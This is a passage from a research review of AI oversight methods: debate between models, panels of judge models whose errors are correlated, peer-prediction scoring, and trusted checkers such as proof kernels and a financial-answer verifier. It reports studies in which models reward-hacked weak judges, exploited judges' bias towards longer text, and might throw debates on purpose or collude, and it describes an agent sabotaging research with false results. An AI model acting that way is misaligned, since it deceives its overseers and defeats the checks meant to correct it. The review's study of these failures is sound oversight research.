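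Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as an oracle whose answers follow no known pattern. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad, so the method is more like the spot checks on a single prover than like an expert who knows where to look. It doesn't help with the one dangerous clause in a long contract, because an argument that every clause is safe is the kind Bob may reject as too fragile.

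### Experiments with hidden texts and missing skills

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask it questions. The difference in results shows what the opponent adds.

The early successes came from tests in which judges answered questions about long stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges couldn't see (Michael and colleagues, 2023; Khan and colleagues, 2024). Debate beat consultancy in both studies, although Michael and colleagues found this only for skilled human debaters and not for GPT-4. The judge can accept a quotation without understanding the rest of the story, much like the patient record at the end of the counting debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the text.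 Some of the gain therefore came from finding the right passage rather than from weighing arguments.

Results were weaker when judges lacked skill rather than access to a text. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton tested weak model judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. These studies used models that are now several generations old.

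Elasky and colleagues returned to the problem with newer models, using programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. The judge could see the task and the proposed answer. A critic, from the same stronger model as the proposer, could agree or disagree with the answer. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

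The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the pairings without a gain, judges tended to report the critic's disagreement as an opinion and verified less than they had without a critic. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, which suggests that the useful part of a debate may be a single well-aimed objection.

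Debaters that train against a judge may learn to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 without, compared with 77.3 when a program checked its answers against the correct ones.

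The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect debate training to end in such manipulation unless developers restrict the players. They could see the problem in mathematics because they had the correct answers, but a developer training a model on disputed claims about the world would not have them.

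### Experiments on facts

Claims about the world are harder because the judge often has no text to consult or calculation to repeat. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may not be able to convince the judge otherwise.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges held a correct general belief about their topic and half held a false one. One group picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which took three short turns each, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per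 cent, a difference well within chance.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrects human judges and consultancy does not. The rise in the debate group is statistically significant, but that group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely anyway. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, chance could easily produce the 9-point gap between their final scores, and the debate group's 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing.

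Model judges gave mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief, reading the debate mostly reinforced that belief. Its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent when the belief was false and rose from 91 to 93 when it was true.

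*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more favourable results for factual claims about COVID-19. People judged these claims more accurately with debate than with consultancy, and those who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most, improving by 15.2 per cent. But most people had heard a good deal about COVID-19 before the experiment, so the judges could use their own knowledge. The reanalysis of earlier oversight experiments showed that such knowledge can make a procedure look better than it is.

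Debaters can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and pick the culprit from two suspects. The participants knew the stories only through the debaters, who weren't allowed to invent evidence. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, length or fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift occurred whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

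None of the four kinds of manipulation had a clear effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so the figure probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary manipulation. But training a debater to win would select for effective manipulations in a similar way, over far more attempts. Honest debaters could use the same techniques, and the verdict might then depend on which side used them better.

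### Two wrong experts and a hidden coin

In most of these experiments on facts, the researchers made sure that one debater argued for the correct answer. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows which answer is correct. If both debaters have learned from the same mistaken reference work that the liver breaks down drug B, they may argue at length about the dose at which drug A matters, and neither will mention the kidneys. They may also give the same answer, which the original rules allow, leaving the judge no dispute to settle.

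When both provers believe the same false answer, assigning one of them to argue the opposite helps only a little. That prover would have to defend a position it considers false, without knowing the facts that make it true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. If this also holds for factual questions, the shared error would win more than half the time.

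Bob might also know the truth and keep quiet. He gains within the game by exposing Alice, but he may care about something outside it. If both debaters are copies of a model that wants drug A on the market, Bob can lose on purpose. The usual reply is that training will correct this, because Bob earns less reward when he withholds winning arguments. Kenton and colleagues offer some support, since debate training raised accuracy even when they had prompted the model to behave in a misaligned way. But training can reinforce only what a model tries, so if Bob never makes the winning argument, training cannot reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking.

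Some disputes also depend on facts that nobody can check. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. The argument about two worlds and one conversation applies here too, because the lying debater can say exactly what an honest one would say if the coin had landed the other way. A second prover therefore doesn't help the judge, who can only guess. It may also be impossible to check whether a patient took drug A on a certain morning if the patient has since died and nobody took a blood sample.

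Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend that admission. Alice could say that no record of the morning exists, and Bob would have to produce one to beat her. This rule protects the judge from a confident wrong answer but leaves the question open. It also fails if judges accept admissions of ignorance too readily, because debaters would then claim ignorance whenever a question was hard.

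### What the defenders assume

Buhl and colleagues, who wrote their safety case sketch partly at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what would have to be true for debate to make a system trustworthy. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to a state in which neither can gain by changing its strategy.
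- In that state, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the share of errors low.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The sketch relies on assumptions for the hard cases. To guard against Bob keeping quiet, it requires evidence that the models aren't passing up rewards by avoiding certain arguments. Nobody knows how to obtain this evidence yet, though Buhl and colleagues suggest approaches such as training Bob further while Alice stays fixed and checking whether her rewards fall. They rely on prover-estimator debate for obfuscated arguments. They also assume that the human judgments at the end of the debates reward correct answers reliably enough, and they exclude questions about values partly because people's biases are likely to be worse there.

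Debate training doesn't correct an error that both debaters and the judge share, because it rewards whatever the judge accepts. The claim that training has reached the right state is also a claim about the world, specifically about the two debaters, and checking it takes considerable expertise. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind today.

They also choose a setting that can tolerate some mistakes. The agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that its developers reset regularly, and continued training gives them a chance to correct errors before they add up. By contrast, a pharmacist who relies on a wrong answer about drugs A and B may harm a patient before anyone retrains the debaters.

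## Are many verifiers more trustworthy than one?

An error that both debaters share can decide a debate, because neither will point it out. Shared errors also limit a simpler remedy, which is to put a claim to several verifiers (an ensemble, in computer science) and follow the majority. The majority vote is meant to catch false claims that fool only a few of the verifiers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

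In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority deserves more trust than its members. An odd number n of voters choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, and one voter's mistakes have no bearing on another's. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises with every pair of voters that joins and approaches 1.

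If nine verifiers are each right 80 per cent of the time, err independently and decide by majority vote, the panel is right whenever at least five of them are. The chance that exactly five are right is 6.6 per cent, rising to 17.6 for six and 30.2 for seven, then 30.2 for eight and 13.4 for all nine. These add up to 98.0 per cent, so the panel is wrong about once in fifty claims, compared with once in five for each member.

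Both conditions matter. If each verifier is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right 27 per cent of the time. A bigger panel is therefore more likely to reach a wrong verdict on a subject where most verifiers hold a false belief. Independence is the harder condition to meet.

### Nine votes that count as two

The dependence between judges can be measured by r, the average correlation between two judges' errors, where a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0. If the judges' errors are independent, r is 0, and if they are always wrong on the same questions, r is 1. Two judges that are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions are both wrong on 4 per cent if r is 0 and on 11 per cent if r is 0.44.

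Averaging n independent votes divides their random scatter, measured as variance, by n. Correlated votes cancel less of it, and a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would leave the same scatter:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For nine judges and r = 0.44, this is 9 / 4.52, or about 2. Adding more judges barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 2.3.

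An invented example shows how such a figure can arise. Out of 100 questions, ten are traps that all nine judges get wrong. On the other 90, each judge is right eight times out of nine, independently of the rest. Each judge is then right 80 per cent of the time, as before, and r is 0.44. The majority gets almost all of the 90 ordinary questions right and none of the traps, so its accuracy is 90 per cent instead of 98, and adding more judges of this kind cannot raise it above 90. A dishonest prover that knew the traps could use them to deceive the panel every time. Unanimous verdicts are less reliable than split ones. All nine judges agree on about 41 questions, of which ten are traps, so a unanimous verdict is right only 76 per cent of the time.

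### How often do models make the same mistake?

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. They used the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

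Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two Helm models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared a wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. A common developer added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy mattered less (about 5 points) than a common developer (7) or a common base architecture (8).

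A plausible reason is that better models have stopped making careless, one-off mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are on questions where one wrong answer is especially tempting. This fits with what Tan and colleagues found, that larger models make fewer varying errors but not fewer constant ones. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, since good models would agree on an answer the key marks as wrong.

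Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend.

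Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but 67 per cent of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). The preference remained across nine judges and 39 models after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A verifier that resembles the prover is therefore likely to accept the prover's mistakes, and a panel of such verifiers may accept them unanimously.

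### Panels against single judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judge models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tests, the judge decides how short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two replies. The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which judges with the same individual error patterns vote independently.

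| Test | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Vote of nine | Best single judge | Vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli tried several fixes. Keeping only the best model from each family left seven judges, which together provided 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between these judges and independent ones. Ten human labellers provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective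 votes on the three text tests, although Kohli had to estimate this from pooled labels.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which reply was better in 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each model was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges, though from different companies, were worth only 1.4 independent ones. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

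Frontier and open-weight models shared few errors with each other. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The eleven models' vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.0 for the six frontier models and 93.3 for the three leading models alone. More effective votes don't guarantee a better verdict, because adding weak judges also lowers the average quality of the votes.

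Copies of one model are even more likely to share errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to interpret each other's hints. It reports that when one run of Claude Opus 5.5 misread a teammate, three more runs on the same situation all did so too in 78 per cent of cases. Four different Claude models, though less accurate individually, all misread a teammate together in 7.5 per cent of cases, only slightly less often than four copies of Opus, which did so in 9.0 per cent.

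### Votes on facts and forecasts

Most of these tests measure reading or taste more than knowledge of the world. Questions about law come closer to the claims at issue, because answering them requires knowing what a country's statutes say. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5 per cent. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

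At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer on 98.7 per cent (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The figure therefore can't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to bring them out. Even when one model is right, a user would still have to know which one to believe.

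Comparing the panel with Gemini is also a harsh test. The 15 models averaged 74.6 per cent, and the vote beat eleven of them. Voting may still be a good choice for someone who has no answer key and can't tell which model is best. But it adds disappointingly little, since 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. That comparison is loose because the human figures come from other research, and an event that surprises everyone produces shared errors even among people who think independently.

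### Wrong in the same places

Perhaps the judges in these panels are too similar in design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models, which reason in text before giving a verdict, with decision models, which are classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer. Two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three inexpensive language models made the same 5,003 judgments, such as how well an essay meets a grading criterion. Human ratings served as the correct answers.

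On the 84 errors that Jev had made with the most confidence on graded scales, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0 per cent of their verdicts. Independent errors would have produced 50.3 per cent, allowing for how often each judge gives that answer elsewhere. For the Decider the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

The overlap limits the benefit of a natural way to combine the two kinds, in which the cheap decision model answers first and passes doubtful cases to a language model. This improves on the language model alone only in cases where the decision model is right and the language model is wrong. With the inexpensive language models as the second stage, the combination gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to set the cut-off for doubt.

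They list several possible causes but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Shared training is an obvious one, and there is slight evidence of it in one case. The code that produced the Decider's training data used GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, and one of the three language judges was a smaller model from the same GPT-5.6 family. The developers of Jev and of the language models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check how much their training overlaps.

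Shared conventions could have the same effect. Human raters gave learners' essays one of the top two grades on 36 per cent of the criteria, while none of the judges in the Jev comparison did so on more than 4 per cent. The raters may have followed habits that the written criteria don't mention. If so, the judges all read an incomplete instruction in the same way, and weren't ignorant of any fact. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters were on items where the raters had disagreed.

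Models can choose the same attractive wrong answer even if they have no training in common. In the Colombian test, the models tended to miss questions whose correct option was "both" or "none of the above" and chose a concrete, plausible option instead. Other questions that nearly all models failed referred to a document they hadn't received or to a court ruling too recent for them to know about. Models trained quite separately could fail on these in the same way.

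Attempts to separate the causes have mostly ruled out possible explanations. Kohli sorted items by how much the human labellers disagreed and found that this measure of difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5 per cent with a finer division. But the items people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for a model. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common method for matching outputs to human preferences, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this kind of training doesn't by itself explain why frontier models' errors are correlated. Goel and colleagues point out that a proper experiment would have to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that.

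### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement among a panel's members can still help identify its errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and right on 290 of these, or 90.9 per cent. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time. A user who passed every contested item to a reliable person would therefore catch about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have to pass on two thirds of the items.

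The 29 errors that all nine judges endorsed would still be accepted. One in eleven of these judges' unanimous verdicts was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 expected from independent judges of the same quality. Researchers sampled these items without trying to fool anyone, so a prover that chooses its own claims could raise the error rate. Disagreement among judges is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is that a claim is true.

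Verifiers that draw on different evidence may be independent even when different models are not. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), a study of how AI agents pool what they know, separates each agent's private evidence from the information they all share. Nine models that learned about drug B from the same reference work have only shared information, so their nine votes repeat one source. A hospital could instead have one verifier check blood samples from volunteers, another check patient records and a third run a laboratory test of the liver enzyme. An error in one check, such as a badly stored blood sample, wouldn't cause an error in another, such as a miscoded record. If each source is right 80 per cent of the time and they fail independently, at least two of the three are right 89.6 per cent of the time.

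Such independence needs checking too. The clerk may have coded the records using the same reference work, or one model may read all three sources and misunderstand them in the same way. The panels measured so far gave every judge the same material, so they don't show how much separate evidence would add. Gathering such evidence also takes more work than asking another model for its opinion.

### Rewarding honest reports without knowing the truth

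A panel is even less trustworthy if its members have reasons to lie. Nobody can reward them for being right when nobody knows the right answer, and if they are rewarded for siding with the majority, they learn to guess what the others will say. The same problem arises when companies pay strangers to rate products or label images. Economists developed peer prediction to address it, which rewards a report for the information it carries about other people's reports.

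Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the method to language models.

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) is to give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads the answer of another participant (the source) and makes the estimate again.
4. The source earns log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).
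5. The participants swap roles, and each one's earnings as a source add up to its score.

Suppose the target answers that drug B leaves the body through the kidneys, and the expert had given that answer a probability of 0.5. If the source also says "kidneys" and the expert's estimate rises to 0.8, the source earns log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the source says "liver" and the estimate falls to 0.2, it earns −0.92. An answer that leaves the estimate unchanged earns zero. The score can reward more than agreement, because a participant that understands a tricky problem can also help the expert predict others' mistakes.

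The main theorem assumes that the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. In that case, no participant gains by lying as long as the others are honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives anyone a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for participants and experts with different starting beliefs, if there are many of them, all from the same population. "Honest" here means a model reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true.

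Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy without any answer key, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In other tests, direct judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked across a hundredfold size difference. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source does more visible damage. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

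If this holds up, judging a system depends less on matching its knowledge, because the expert can be a small model with little knowledge. The pool of participants must contain the knowledge instead. With four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant lied, but higher when two or three did. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though they were mixed when three of the four lied. The theorems cover a participant that lies on its own, but not several that coordinate.

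Participants can do the same damage without colluding if they share a mistake. Suppose all but one have learned from the faulty reference work and honestly answer "liver". With the same probabilities as before, a source that says "liver" now earns 0.47, and the one that correctly says "kidneys" loses 0.92. The source that answered correctly could avoid this loss only if the expert knew that the others were likely to be mistaken.

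The results by subject suggest that this matters in practice. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

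## Can the regress end in narrow components that are already trusted?

Adding models to a panel doesn't help if all of them have learned the same falsehood. Another strategy is to divide a knowledgeable verifier's work among narrow trusted components, such as proof checkers, registries and measuring instruments. These may contain no medical knowledge, but people can test each one separately without relying on a general-purpose model, so the chain of verifiers can stop there.

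### A small program that checks long proofs

Mathematics is the best example. Proof assistants such as Lean let people write proofs in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the rest of the software doesn't need to be trusted, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from. A proof that the kernel accepts can therefore be trusted even if the language model that found it is unreliable or dishonest.

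*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes two ways to keep the trusted part small. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the proof assistant stores the whole proof in basic logical steps. The file may be huge, but a sceptic can check it with a small program of their own. The LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s when computers had too little memory to store long proofs, keeps only the theorems. Its kernel can create a theorem only by applying the rules of logic to axioms or earlier theorems. A sceptic has no stored proof to check, so they have to trust the kernel.

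Lean's kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which applies Lean to patents. The kernel only checks whether a given proof establishes a given statement. A specialist can read all of its code, whereas nobody can determine what a large language model will do by reading its parameters.

The kernel may still contain errors. *Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three remedies: testing the program, writing a second version independently, and proving the program correct. A public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs competing checkers on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject.

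Such precautions proved necessary in the summer of 2026, when Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs. A soundness bug lets someone prove the statement "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean (2026) describes one such bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar, in its July release notes. Kumar showed that one false proof could pass both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug in each. Lean also reports that in August an OpenAI researcher used internal models to find another bug, which an OpenAI agent turned into two different proofs of "False". Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof that relied on yet another bug in the official kernel.

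Independent proof checkers can therefore share weaknesses, as models do, and a strong prover can search for them. But when someone finds a bug in a kernel, programmers can fix the faulty lines and rerun the old proofs. Nobody can correct a falsehood that a language model has learned as precisely. Each further step of the regress leaves less to check, as with the divisor check.

### Programs, registries and instruments

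Components outside mathematics can play a similar role. Running a program shows its output for a given input, which is enough to check a calculation but not to show that it was the right one to make. A registry can confirm that a study or a company filing exists, if people entered the records correctly.

Unlike a proof checker, a measuring instrument takes input from the physical world. A laboratory can measure the level of drug B in a blood sample, and it has reason to trust the reading if the instrument gives correct results for samples of known content. But the reading applies only to that sample, and doesn't show whether a nurse put the right patient's name on the tube.

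### The drug claim in five parts

Suppose a prover says that a 2019 trial showed drug A raises the blood level of drug B by half, and that the same will happen in a particular patient. In this invented trial, 24 volunteers took B alone and later with A, and their average level of B rose from 40 to 60 nanograms per millilitre. The prover's claim has at least five parts.

| Part of the claim | Narrow component | What is left to judgment |
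|---|---|---|
| The study exists | A registry of publications or trials | Whether it is the study the prover means |
| The figures are quoted correctly | A program that compares the quotation with the article | Whether the passage means the same in context |
| The statistics follow | A program that repeats the calculation | Whether the method suits the data |
| The trial was sound | Registration dates and calibration records, for some points | Whether the volunteers took their tablets, whether missing data matter, whether anyone invented results |
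| The result applies to this patient | Blood tests and medication records, for some points | Whether the patient differs from the volunteers in a way that matters |

The third part is easy to check if the article gives enough detail. Suppose the standard deviation of the volunteers' individual changes was 30. The standard error of the average rise is then 30/√24, or 6.1, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 33 nanograms. A few lines of code can confirm the interval without any information about drugs.

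Passing the first three checks is little evidence for the last two parts. A badly run trial can exist, contain the quoted figures and have correct arithmetic. A prover who can choose such a trial will pass all three checks every time, however reliable the tools are.

The doctor could settle much of the fifth part by measuring the patient's level of B before and after starting A. But by the second measurement the patient would already have been exposed to the possible danger, and a rise could have another cause, such as failing kidneys. The measurements also wouldn't show whether the 2019 trial was sound.

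### Checking answers about company accounts

Company accounts suit this strategy much better than medicine does. US companies label the figures in their filings in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which shows what each figure measures, for which period and in which unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these labels to check language models' numerical answers.

1. A language model reads the question and passages from the filing. It proposes a plan that names the figures, period, units and formula needed for the check.
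2. A program looks up the figures in the labelled data. The filed values replace any values the model read from the text.
3. The program looks for an authority for the formula in a fixed order: the question itself, the calculations declared in the company's filing, a hand-compiled registry of financial definitions and, last, the text of the filing.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetical constraints, checks whether the answer matches the result to within rounding.

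VeriFin abstains if it can't establish a figure or find an authority for the formula. The answer being tested doesn't influence the figures or the formula, so a fluent explanation can't affect the outcome.

One question asks for Apple's operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. The filing lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, for a total of $62,151 million. An answer of $57,467 million would look plausible because it is the correct total for 2024, but it would fail the check.

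Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six models' answers to three sets of questions. They built one set, XBRLFiling, and took the other two from existing benchmarks. The table gives the results for the strongest model and one of the weaker ones. Coverage is the share of questions on which VeriFin accepted or rejected the answer, and accuracy is the share of those decisions that were right.

| Answers by | Questions | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Abstentions | Coverage | Accuracy |
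|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | 560 | 37 | 0 | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 28 | 80 | 80.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 6 | 20 | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XBRLFiling (600) | 35 | 73 | 10 | 98.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FinanceBench (67) | 10 | 7 | 34 | 49.3% | 78.8% |

VeriFin never accepted an answer that the researchers knew to be wrong. On XBRLFiling, it rejected 482 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, while a language model acting as judge accepted 167 of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers. A more cautious verifier doesn't always accept fewer right answers. VeriFin accepted 304 right answers from another model, Qwen3-30B, while the judge accepted only 166.

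Its rejections were much less reliable. Of the correct Qwen2.5-7B answers that VeriFin either accepted or rejected, it rejected about two thirds. When GPT-5.5 answered the XBRLFiling questions, 37 of the 40 answers VeriFin rejected were correct. A user can therefore rely on an acceptance but shouldn't take a rejection as evidence that a good model made a mistake.

The questions also favoured the method. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the calculations that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin uses those same calculations as an authority. Nineteen of the registry's 59 metric definitions are specific to FinanceBench. Coverage would probably be lower for questions that nobody had prepared for. The wrong answers were ordinary mistakes by language models, not the work of a prover looking for weaknesses in VeriFin.

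All these checks rely on the company's filing. If Apple had misreported its research spending, VeriFin would confirm a total based on the misreported figure. This doesn't matter when the question is about what the filing reports, but someone would still have to audit the company to find out what Apple really spent.

### What an anchor can guarantee

VeriFin's verdicts can't be better than the filings, and any verifier depends on its anchor in the same way. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a scale, Verification Autonomy Levels, that sorts verifiers by their anchor and by what a pass guarantees.

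| Level | Anchor | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem | The answer follows the rules |
| L2 | Independent evidence, such as a measurement or a known answer | The proposed answer is correct |
| L3 | A formal system that can decide a certain property | No answer is missing, within stated limits |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | No answer is missing anywhere in the domain |
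| L5 | A universal verifier | Everything, which is impossible |

The scale doesn't measure accuracy, and a good L2 verifier may be right more often than one at L3. Asking a second language model doesn't raise a verifier above L0, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Yin also warns that an anchor certifies only one kind of thing. For example, a record that a doctor approved a prescription doesn't show that the patient received the drug or that it worked.

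The most important boundary is between L2 and L3. Suppose a prover gives x = 2 as the solution of x² = 2x. Substituting 2 makes both sides 4, so the check passes, but it can't show that x = 0 is missing. Yin saw the same failure in a test problem whose answers were 0 and 2. The remedy was to have a program solve the equation and compare its full set of solutions with the prover's. Checking more of the prover's candidates would not have helped, because 0 was not among them.

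Yin calls the guarantee that nothing is missing "completeness", but this differs from the completeness of a proof system, so "exhaustiveness" is a less confusing name.

According to Yin, checks of claims about the open world can't go beyond L2. They can confirm an answer against evidence but never show that nothing is missing, because no formal system contains all the relevant facts. In the drug example, the tools may confirm every study the prover cites, but the prover may have left out five others that found no effect.

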